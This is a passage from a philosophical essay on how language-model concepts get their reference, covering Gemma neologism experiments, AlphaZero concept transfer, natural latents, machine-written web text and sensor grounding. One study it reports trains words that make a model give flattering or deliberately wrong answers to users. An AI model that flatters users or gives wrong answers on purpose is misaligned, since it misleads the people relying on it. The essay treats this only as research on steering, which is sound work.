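People can at least ask about "Zib" and "City 50337" by name. A model also has *inferred concepts*, which are variables that match no word in the training text. Training forms them because they help the model predict.

Suppose a model learns from the diaries of people who lived in a mountain valley three centuries ago. On some mornings, people in the lowest houses wrote that they had woken with headaches, and that their candles had burned dimly in the night or a caged bird had died. None of them connected these events, which happened because carbon dioxide was seeping from the ground and collecting in the low houses on windless nights. The model has an internal state, K, that becomes active when an entry mentions one of these events and makes the model predict mentions of the others with higher probability.

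K is related to old words such as "headache", "candle" and "bird", much as "X" in the toy theory was related to "glows" and "repels". But no writer ever introduced K, so it can't inherit a reference from human use.

### Paraphrased, taught or uninterpreted

We can classify concepts like this by how well people understand them. A concept is *paraphrasable* if people can say what it stands for in existing words. K is paraphrasable for modern readers, who can call it "carbon dioxide in the bedroom", but it was not for the diarists. A concept is *teachable* if people can learn from examples where it applies but can't put it into words, as someone might learn to recognise a composer's style. It is *uninterpreted* if nobody has yet worked out what it stands for. A chemist who explained K to the diarists would change its classification without changing anything in the model.

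A familiar label can hide how much of a concept remains uninterpreted. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest marking the word "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", to remind people that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

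### Four accounts of one state

Lewis's rule needs a theory that contains K, so somebody first has to turn the model's probabilities into sentences. They might write that K comes into low houses on some nights, and that when it does, candles burn dimly, birds die and people wake with headaches. If exactly one thing fits these sentences, K refers to it. Carbon dioxide fits, but suppose a trace of radon, which doesn't dim candles or cause headaches, always rises with it. If the theory is only that K *comes with* these events, both gases fit, so K refers to nothing. If the theory is that K *causes* them, only carbon dioxide fits. The model's probabilities may not settle which verb is right.

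On Ramsey's account, K doesn't name anything. The model's theory is only that *something* comes into the low houses on certain nights and plays this role, which is still true if two gases fit equally well. But the claim may be very weak. If "something" can be any set of nights, then the set of nights on which any of these events occurred might fit, and the claim adds nothing to what the diaries already imply about candles, birds and headaches. The claim is stronger if "comes into the house" keeps its ordinary meaning, because a set of nights can't come into a house.

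One can also hold that K helps the model predict text but refers to nothing, just as "the average family with 1.8 children" refers to no actual family. There is then no fact about which gas K stands for, and nothing to settle when two candidates fit equally well. This view is plausible for some states, such as one that helps the model keep track of where a line will end. But it seems to leave out why K would help the model predict diaries from another valley where the gas collects, and not from one where bad wine causes the headaches. The gas explains that difference. Someone who holds this view can accept the explanation and still deny that K refers to the gas, but they then need another reason to think that the model knows anything about the valley.

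On the selection account, K represents whatever training selected it to track. That could be something in the world or only a pattern in the text, the same problem we met with reports of rain. If it is something in the world, the account can distinguish the two gases even when K's relations fit both equally well. K represents carbon dioxide, because without it the diarists would have had no headaches to record, whereas removing the radon would not have changed their entries. If both gases had contributed to every headache, the account couldn't distinguish them, and the best candidate would be the mixture. The account therefore settles some ties that Lewis's rule cannot. But applying it requires knowing what led people to write what they wrote, which researchers seldom know for a state that nobody has interpreted.

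### A choice that no word marks

We invented K, so we knew about the gas from the start. *Connecting the Dots* includes a real task of this type, Mixture of Functions, in which the researchers knew what the hidden variable was but didn't name it in the training data.

For each training run, the researchers picked two functions from a list of five: add 5, subtract 1, multiply by 3, halve and round down, and take the remainder after dividing by 2. Each training example used one of the two, chosen at random, and gave three inputs with their outputs. One example turned 76 into 75, 45 into 44 and −19 into −20. Another from the same run turned −26 into −78, −96 into −288 and 93 into 279. The instructions were only something like "Map the input to the output", and they gave no indication that there was a fixed set of functions or how many it contained.

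The researchers trained twenty GPT-3.5 models, two for each of the ten possible pairs of functions, on 6,000 examples each. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They split the probability between two numbers for the first input, when either function might be in use. They then used the first answer to work out which function applied to the rest.

The researchers next asked the models which of the five functions could have been in use. An answer counted as correct only if it named both right functions and no others. The models did better than the baseline but poorly overall. They also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were and what the largest or smallest possible output was. For the number of functions, the baseline was the untrained GPT-3.5, which gave the right answer a probability of about 20%, no better than guessing among five options.

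So the models connected an unnamed variable with words they already knew, such as "adds 5", though only weakly. The main questions were also multiple-choice, so a model had to recognise a paraphrase, which is easier than producing one. It is less clear what the models had learned before they were questioned. They had seen each input about 45 times with each function, so they could have memorised many of the outputs. Someone who regards inferred concepts as devices for prediction could say that the models had a well-organised table of inputs and outputs, and that the questions prompted them to look for a function that fitted it.

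The task also contains small ties between realizers. In a run that used "subtract 1" and "halve and round down", an example might begin by turning 2 into 1, which fits both functions. If the next input is 10, the output could be 9 or 5, and a good model should divide its probability between them. Under Lewis's rule, there is then no unique function for the model's state to refer to, even though the program that wrote the example had already chosen one. Ramsey's account describes the state well, since the model has evidence only that one of the two functions is in use.

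### Coining a word for the model

If people and models have different concepts, one remedy is to coin new words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for this and consider the objection that people can already describe any new idea by combining existing words. They concede that any machine concept may have such a description, though perhaps a long and clumsy one. They reply that nobody wants to describe a house each time they mention one, and that short words also combine into new ones, such as "houseboat". If that concession is right, every concept a model infers can in principle be described in existing words, and new words are a convenience. But people might still be unable to find the description.

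Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the proposal on a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. For each kind of answer they wanted, they added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's vector. Each training example contained a question, a request for that kind of answer ("Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank), and a suitable answer, but no explanation of the word. The answers were all a single sentence long for one word, flattering to the user for another, and wrong for a third.

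Across seven concepts, each new word moved the model an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant and replaced the word in the request with the reply. The best single-word synonym for each concept moved the model 39% of the way on average. A longer description, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, moved it 83% of the way.

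The descriptions are stranger than the average suggests, although that average looks like good evidence that a model can paraphrase what it has learned. The model described the word for wrong answers as a request for replies that might be a random string of characters, a single word or a refusal to engage. This description moved the model 127% of the way, so the model's answers were worse than those in the training examples. But "wrong" doesn't mean "random or unhelpful", since "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is wrong but fluent and sounds helpful. Replacing a word with its paraphrase tests whether the two affect the model similarly, and phrases with different meanings can do that.

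The model also gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Google's larger Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, because it means the same as the new word to models but not to people. "Lack" is an old, ordinary word, and nobody who wrote the training text used it to mean "brief". Its effect on the models' replies therefore seems to depend on something other than how human writers used it, although a reader might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave a lot out.

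Some of the other synonyms may reveal little about what the model learned, because they look like traces of each new word's starting point. The researchers initialized each new word with the vector for an ordinary one, either "accurate" or "single". The synonyms for the word that produced short answers included "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and those for the word that made the model say "like" more often included "solitary", "lone" and "single". For the "like" word, even the long description moved the model only 32% of the way, although people can paraphrase that concept in five words.

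All seven concepts came from people, so these tests are about teaching human concepts to a model. Another experiment used a concept closer to a machine's own. Its new word stood for answers to which a Gemini model gave a higher probability than it gave to a reference answer. The trained word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. People can define this concept exactly, but few could read two answers and tell which one Gemini would give the higher probability. A paraphrase can therefore specify what a concept applies to without enabling people to apply it.

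### Lessons for world champions

Chess provides the opposite case, in which people can learn to apply a concept but can't say what it is. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or commentary. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could nevertheless predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal states. The reference of these states can't come from human words. If they stand for features of chess positions, that must be because AlphaZero received positions as input and training selected states that helped it win.

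In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then searched the network's internal numbers for candidate concepts, which were directions along which the preferred sequence scored higher at every step.

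Two tests removed most of the candidate concepts. First, a concept had to be teachable to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This version usually disagreed with the final one about the best move in positions that exemplified the concept. The test excluded 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the concept had to be easier to reconstruct from the network's states during AlphaZero's own games than from its states during games between grandmasters, which excluded 27.1% of the rest.

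The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave the concepts no names or descriptions. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
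|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept because the sample was so small. They also had no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games, so the players may have learned to look for unnatural moves in general. One result from the test with the weaker program supports that worry. Puzzles chosen for a concept taught the program more than randomly chosen positions did, but they also made it better at the random positions, so they may simply have been better lessons.

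The researchers tried to describe one of the concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, retreats, and in some lines later sacrifices its queen. In another, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. They describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of one's own pieces, but that description would fit much good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common.

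A concept that people can teach only by example resembles a paradigm term such as "gold", with the set of puzzles as its sample. But a sample works only if its members share something that sets them apart. If the puzzles share several features, a name for "whatever these have in common" could refer to any of them, which is the same tie that K had with the two gases. The direction in AlphaZero's network could help break the tie because it gives a definite result for positions nobody has looked at yet, though it wouldn't show the grandmasters what that result represents.

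### What a model is ready to put into words

In both the chess and Gemma studies, people had to decide where to look. A method from Anthropic instead starts with what a model could say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare part of a model's processing to the small part of mental activity that people can report and use in deliberate reasoning. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that a model's internal activity is "poised to verbalize". It does this by measuring how that activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*

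The model can report, reason with and flexibly use the representations that the lens picks out, but most of its processing is not available in this way. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these representations in a band of intermediate layers, between the stages that take in the text and those that produce the next token. The two are neuroscientists whose work on consciousness inspired the comparison to a global workspace, and they discussed the findings with one of Anthropic's researchers while the report was still being revised.

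If this is right, a model's inferred concepts divide into those with a regular route to human words and those without one. The second group is probably larger and may contain most of the uninterpreted concepts. Even a concept with a regular route to words may lack a paraphrase. K makes the model more likely to write "headache", "candle" and "bird". A method that interprets a state by its effects on output would presumably list those words, which are signs of the gas but don't name it. The model could be able to describe everything the gas does and still be unable to identify it. A reader who knew chemistry could apply Lewis's rule to the list, just as she could have done with the diaries.

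### Several hidden variables for the same data

All this assumes that the model has a definite variable for people to interpret, which successful prediction doesn't guarantee. Suppose two neighbours in the valley each write one word every morning, "well" or "ill". They both write "well" on 34% of mornings and both write "ill" on 34%. On the remaining 32% they disagree, and each is equally likely to be the one who writes "ill".

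One explanation is that there are two kinds of night, good and bad, which are equally common. After a good night each neighbour has an 80% chance of being well, independently of the other, and after a bad night each has an 80% chance of being ill. The probability that both are well is then

$$\tfrac12(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.34.$$

Another explanation has three kinds of night. On 18% of nights both neighbours are sure to wake up well, on 18% both are sure to wake up ill, and on the other 64% each has an even chance, independently of the other. The probability that both are well is

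$$0.18+0.64\times\tfrac14=0.34.$$

Both explanations also give the right figures for disagreement, so the diaries couldn't distinguish between them however many mornings they covered. Even a third neighbour's diary wouldn't help, because both explanations imply that all three will be well 26% of the time. A fourth diary would help, since all four neighbours should be well on 20.6% of mornings if there are two kinds of night and on 22% if there are three. Whether prediction can identify a hidden variable can therefore depend on how many of its separate effects the data record.

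A third explanation has no hidden variable. The first neighbour's word is chosen by coin toss, and the second neighbour writes the same word 68% of the time. More diaries can't rule out this kind of explanation, because each new word can depend on all the words before it. A language model also calculates each word's probability from the words before it, so it doesn't need a variable for kinds of night to predict well, though having one may be the most efficient way to do so.

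Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) ran into this problem in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*. A model may use different strategies to answer the same question, as a mathematician may prove a theorem by contradiction or by induction. The two researchers added a variable to a trained model to record which strategy it was using. But the model already predicted its own answers perfectly well without the variable. If training rewarded only matching those answers, a version that ignored the variable could score as well as any other. A standard training method did leave the variable unused.

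Altabaa and Lafferty then changed the method to reward the variable for reducing uncertainty, especially where several next tokens were plausible, which is often where a solution commits to one strategy. On a set of algorithmic tasks, including sorting and finding paths through a grid, the variable came to match the strategies they had in mind and carried the same strategy from one problem to another. The original model's internal states had already contained information about the strategy. Altabaa and Lafferty could confirm the match because they had labelled the strategies beforehand and kept the labels out of training, but nobody has such labels for a concept that people haven't thought of.

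### When one agent's variables fix another's

People may not need to know which hidden variables a model has, as long as they can translate those variables into their own. Van Benthem treats translation between two logical systems as a generalised kind of definition, in which each basic notion of one system is defined in the language of the other. In *Natural Latents* (2025), the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell study a probabilistic version of the problem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers.

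Split the data into two parts. The simplest version of their result has two conditions:

- Bob's latent accounts for every connection between the parts, so that once we know its value, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- Either part on its own is enough to work out the value of Alice's latent.

The proof starts by fixing the value of Bob's latent, which makes the two parts independent. Alice can calculate her latent from either part and will always get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

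Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it meets both conditions. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent for the same two parts, each can translate the other's. This also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions guarantee translation without further assumptions.

The neighbours' diaries fail the second condition. If there are two kinds of night, a single neighbour's word identifies the kind only 80% of the time. The two explanations indeed don't translate into each other, because a night on which each neighbour had an even chance could have been either good or bad.

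A coin that lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time comes closer. If Alice has a record of 244 tosses, each half is long enough to identify the bias with about 90% accuracy, so the verdicts from the two halves agree at least 82% of the time. Two independent quantities can't agree more often than either one takes its most probable value. So if Bob has any latent that makes the two halves independent, he can use it to predict Alice's first-half verdict at least 82% of the time.

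The conditions are much harder to meet for K. Suppose Alice is the model, Bob is a reader without chemistry, and the two parts of the data are the diaries from the east and west sides of the valley. Each side's diaries alone would have to be enough to tell whether the gas came that night, which is possible if there are many diarists. Bob's concepts would also have to account for everything that connects the two sides, including the weather, the festivals and the price of grain. If he has never thought of anything like the gas, they don't explain the connection that K captures, and the theorem doesn't apply. It guarantees a translation only if his concepts already determine whether K is active, perhaps in some complicated combination that he has never noticed. It also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and people almost certainly don't predict text the way a model does.

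Being able to translate between two concepts doesn't show that they refer to the same thing either. Suppose one chemist explains the diaries by carbon dioxide and another, who is mistaken about what causes headaches, explains them by radon. The gases always occur together, so the two chemists' latents are active on the same nights, and each is a function of the other. The chemists could translate each other's predictions perfectly while talking about different gases. They would discover the difference only if one of them tested the air or someone found a valley where the gases occurred separately.

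## Does the anchor hold when the text is machine-written or the model has other inputs?

The case for anchors has so far rested on the assumptions that people wrote the text a model learns from and that the model has no other inputs. Both were more accurate for the models of 2020 than they are for current ones. The web pages that developers collect for training now include a lot of text written by earlier models, and many systems also take in photographs, read sensors and run programs.

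### How much of the text is machine-written

The most careful estimate for the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, dated January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train models on. They ran the pages through software that detects AI writing and corrected for its mistakes. They used pages from before 2022 to help estimate how often the software flags human writing, and texts of known origin to estimate how often it misses a model's writing. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

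In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on a much lower share, 10%, of English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but reported the share of pages it flagged, without a correction. The correction alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the detector would have to miss about seven in ten of the relevant pages to turn a true share of 33% into 10%. The two teams also chose their pages differently. For instance, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

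Both figures cover everything in the archive, however old. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Pew Research Center, which published their study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages have a date. A team from Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive also arrived at about 35% for websites that were new in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

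The share of machine-written text in training data could be higher or lower than its share of the web, because developers filter web pages and also generate text themselves. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by having models rephrase web text. The developers drew the training text from a mix of 20 trillion tokens, and the generated text made up about two-fifths of that mix if all of it was included once. In *K2-V2* (2025), the developers gave priority to natural text in the first stage of training, which used about 12 trillion tokens, and introduced more synthetic text later. *It's All Training* (2026) presents models that learned only from synthetic text, which their developers built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

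The developers counted only the text they knew to be synthetic, so these figures leave out any AI-written pages they unknowingly collected from the web. The companies behind the largest commercial models rarely publish such figures.

### One more link

Suppose a diarist writes "It rained all morning and my shoes are ruined", a model rephrases this as "The shoes didn't survive a wet morning", and a second model trains on the result. The second model's use of "wet" is one link further than the first's from the person who saw the rain. On the causal theory of names, a longer chain doesn't by itself stop a word from referring. "Aristotle" still refers to Aristotle after many generations of speakers, most of whom knew little about him, because each speaker only had to continue the previous speaker's use. If training can make the first model's words continue the diarist's usage, it can make the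 second model's words continue the first's.

The evidence does weaken as it passes from model to model. In the earlier example of a diary about the weather, the probability that it had rained was 79% given an entry that said "rain", and 72% given a state in a model that had read the entry. Suppose more models follow, each taking its information from the one before and getting it wrong 5% of the time. The probability of rain is 67% given the second model's state, but only 34% given the twentieth's, close to the 30% we would have assumed without the diary. The word "rain" in the twentieth model's output would still be about rain, but it would be almost no evidence of that day's weather.

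Some synthetic text is based more directly on human writing than this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on another new model, separates *semi-synthetic* text, such as augmented web pages, from *fully synthetic* tasks and solutions that models generate from scratch. A model that rephrases the diary has the diarist's sentence in its input, so its "shoes" comes from her word as well as from its own training. If a model makes up an arithmetic problem about a farmer with twelve sheep, "sheep" comes only from its training. The word can still refer to sheep, but the problem doesn't report anyone's observation of a farm.

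### How "Madagascar" moved

A short chain can also go wrong. In 1973 Gareth Evans objected to Kripke with the example of "Madagascar." A form of the name once referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what sailors had told him and applied it to the island. He presumably meant to use the name as the sailors did. By Kripke's account, his "Madagascar" should therefore have referred to the mainland, and so should ours, but the name now refers to the island.

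Evans explained the shift by proposing that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. Marco Polo's first use may just have been a mistake about the mainland. But later travellers and mapmakers used the name for the island, and before long almost all the information people associated with it came from the island, so the name came to refer to the island.

A model could start a shift of this kind. In an imaginary town, a square building on the hill is called Halden Tower, and a round tower by the harbour has no name. A model confuses the two and writes travel guides that put Halden Tower by the harbour. A second model trains on the guides and repeats the mistake. The name still refers to the building on the hill, though through a longer chain, so both models have written something false about that building. Then visitors start posting photographs of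 the round tower as "Halden Tower", mapmakers copy them, and eventually the townspeople adopt the name too. It now refers to the round tower, and a third model that trains on the townspeople's writing will inherit the new reference.

If reference simply follows the dominant source of information, models could perhaps complete the shift without people. They might keep attaching the name to details from visitors' reviews of the round tower until most of the information attached to it came from that tower. Evans later held that a name's reference depends mainly on its producers, the people who have dealings with its bearer, and a model that only reads has no dealings with either tower. On that view, models can spread the mistake, but only people at the harbour can turn it into a new use of the name.

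Both views require a round tower to exist. If a model makes up a glass roof for Halden Tower, it adds a falsehood but gives the name nothing new to refer to. So mixing up two real things is more likely to change what a name refers to than inventing a detail is.

### Losing words without losing what they refer to

The better-known worry about machine-written text is *model collapse*. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues reported that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, rare kinds of text disappear first, and later generations degrade badly. In one example, the ninth generation of a small language model was given a passage about medieval church towers and produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

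Later results were less alarming. As Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, summarise them, Matthias Gerstgrasser and his colleagues reported that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. A simple case shows why this helps. Take the unigram model, which copies single words at random from its training text, and have it produce a new text as long as the old one. If "Peano" occurs once in the old text, the probability that it doesn't occur in the new one is about

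$$e^{-1}\approx 0.37.$$

Once the word "Peano" has disappeared from the text, no later generation can bring it back. If each text replaces the one before, the probability that "Peano" has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. If the developers keep the original text and add each new one to it, the word never disappears, because the original text still contains it.

Every word that survives this process was copied, through successive models, from a word that a person wrote, so its chain is intact. The vocabulary shrinks, but the remaining words refer to what they always did. The ninth-generation model's "jackrabbit" presumably still refers to jackrabbits, even though the blue-tailed ones it describes don't exist. If collapse goes so far that the output is gibberish, whole sentences lose their meaning because they lack what Lederman and Mahowald call glue. In the Halden Tower case,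 by contrast, the name can come to refer to something else while remaining just as common and appearing among the same words, so a measure of variety would not detect the change.

Lost variety still matters because it leaves fewer anchors. A study of new websites found that more AI text went with less variety of meaning, according to a summary quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). A developer can also choose a narrow starting point, as with the models trained on 50,000 Wikipedia articles. One such model declined to answer 67% of questions about things outside those articles, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. Declining is sensible for a model with few anchors, and it doesn't indicate that the words the model does have are without reference.

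### When people learn their words from models

In the example of Halden Tower, people changed what a name referred to after a model had misled them. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that models could change a community's language in this way much more widely. If Putnam was right that the meaning of a word depends partly on how a community uses it, anything that changes the community's use can change the meaning. In the process they call *recursive semantic normalization*, a model produces a phrase, people adopt it, institutions keep it in circulation, and it becomes part of the language that other people hear and later models learn from. Because many people use the same few models, they choose from similar phrases, and small effects can add up.

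Liapis and Panagopoulos look for three signs that a phrase has become a norm and is not just common: people correct others who depart from it, expect one another to use it, or write it into documents such as style guides and templates. They imagine teachers who adopt a model's wording for their feedback and then put it in the marking criteria. Suppose, for example, the criteria say that a persuasive essay answers the other side's objections, and teachers take marks off essays that don't. After some years, nobody at the school calls a one-sided essay "persuasive", however many readers it convinces. A later model trained on the marked essays learns a use of "persuasive" that an earlier model helped to establish.

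This is a more serious problem for anchors than a name changing its reference, as "Madagascar" did. What "Madagascar" refers to doesn't depend on any model's theory of the world. If people learn from models how to apply "persuasive", the models' theory partly determines what the word applies to, so the word can't be an independent check on that theory. "Wet" is much safer, because someone who steps in a puddle can apply the word without a model's help.

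There is good evidence that this is happening to the frequency of words, but almost none that it is happening to their meanings. Studies that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech. In experiments, brief exposure to a chatbot's wording led people to adopt it, and writing with a model biased towards one side of a debate changed the opinions people expressed, but researchers have observed such effects mainly within single sessions. Liapis and Panagopoulos know of no evidence yet that the concepts people use or the inferences they accept have changed, and they have no systematic evidence of their three signs either. People can also resist, as when "delve" became less common in the abstracts of scientific preprints after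 it became known as a word ChatGPT often uses.

### What a camera adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model that can look at a wet street may still need other people's word for "wet". They hold that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. On their account, those states must carry information about the world and must have been selected for carrying it. Images aren't necessary because a model can meet both conditions through text, and they aren't sufficient because a model with a camera can fail the second condition.

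One of Coelho Mollo and Millière's examples is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned photographs and released in 2021. Training made each photograph's vector more similar to the vector for its own caption and less similar to those for other captions. They see nothing in this procedure that selects for being right about dogs rather than for matching pictures with words. Another example is SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model divides an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps and a robot carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot came back with an apple, so they conclude that the robot's body doesn't help the model's words refer to things.

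They do accept a system that Felix Hill and his colleagues trained in 2020 to move around a virtual room. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". It then had to pick up the dax, and got a reward only if it chose the right object. Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and the robot's movements together. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that at least some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that the two seemed to be starting to accept that coupling a system to its environment could make a real difference.

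Cojocariu thinks contact with the world is necessary. He points out that a cat tracking a mouse is closely connected with it without having any words. A small child can point and say "dog!" before she can answer the question "What is a dog?", and he thinks language models can do only the second. But he wouldn't consider a camera enough, because he thinks grounding depends on what an organism experiences. So he agrees that extra inputs aren't sufficient, and his reason would apply equally to the robots.

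Coelho Mollo and Millière may be too quick to dismiss CLIP. They accept that Othello-GPT can represent the board because this helps it predict moves. Responding to dogs likewise helps CLIP match photographs of dogs with their captions, and a camera records what is in front of it regardless of what anyone believes. One could object that CLIP responds only to pixel patterns that dogs tend to produce, but a similar objection would apply to the frog and its flies.

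Their argument is about reference, but an observation term also needs a way of telling whether it applies. The blind woman's "red" refers to red things, but she can't pick them out. CLIP can, at least roughly, from photographs. If its "red" inherits a reference from the people who wrote the captions, and its own image input lets it apply the word, then it has more or less what Carnap wanted from an observation term, though the word's meaning still comes from people.

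### The thermometer and the logbook

A sensor reading usually reaches a language model as text, such as "Cold store: 3 °C". Unlike a diary entry, the reading doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the temperature, and the model can often get another one.

Imagine a system that looks after a cold store, where the food should be at −18 °C. The keeper has written "Noon: −18, all well" in the logbook, but the thermometer's noon reading is 3 °C. Suppose the store has thawed on 5% of days. The keeper writes "all well" on 99% of frozen days, but also on 10% of thawed days, because she sometimes copies the previous entry. The thermometer reads above zero on 98% of thawed days and, because of faults, on 1% of frozen days.

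With only the logbook to go on, the model should be 99.5% sure that the food is frozen. The thermometer reading brings this down to

$$\frac{0.95\times0.99\times0.01}{0.95\times0.99\times0.01+0.05\times0.10\times0.98}\approx 0.66.$$

The store is probably still frozen, because a faulty thermometer is more likely than a thaw on a day when the keeper copied her entry. But if a second thermometer, whose faults are independent of the first's, also reads above zero, the probability that the store is frozen falls to about 2%. The model should then conclude that the logbook is wrong. Reading the first thermometer again would have helped much less, because a broken thermometer is likely to stay broken.

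At that point the two readings serve as the observation and the logbook is the claim being tested, because the readings depend more reliably on the state of the store than the keeper's entry does. These roles can be reversed. Suppose instead that the second thermometer had read −18 °C and the keeper had gone in and reported that the ice cream was rock hard. The model should then accept her report and look for a problem with the first thermometer, which may be broken or hanging in the corridor.

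It is less clear whether the language model itself observes, since its parameters don't change when a reading arrives. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in a system like this belongs to the model, to its temporary state, or to the whole loop of model and tools, and leave the question open. Under their second condition, it would matter whether developers had trained the model on tasks in which it succeeded by using readings.

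People give the observation its meaning, whichever source it comes from. The reading contradicts the logbook only if both give the temperature of the same room on the same scale. The thermometer can't establish that, because engineers chose the scale and somebody typed the label "Cold store". If the label had said "Corridor", the same number would not have contradicted the logbook. The model needs the number to check whether what the keeper wrote is true, but it relies on people's words to know what the number measures.
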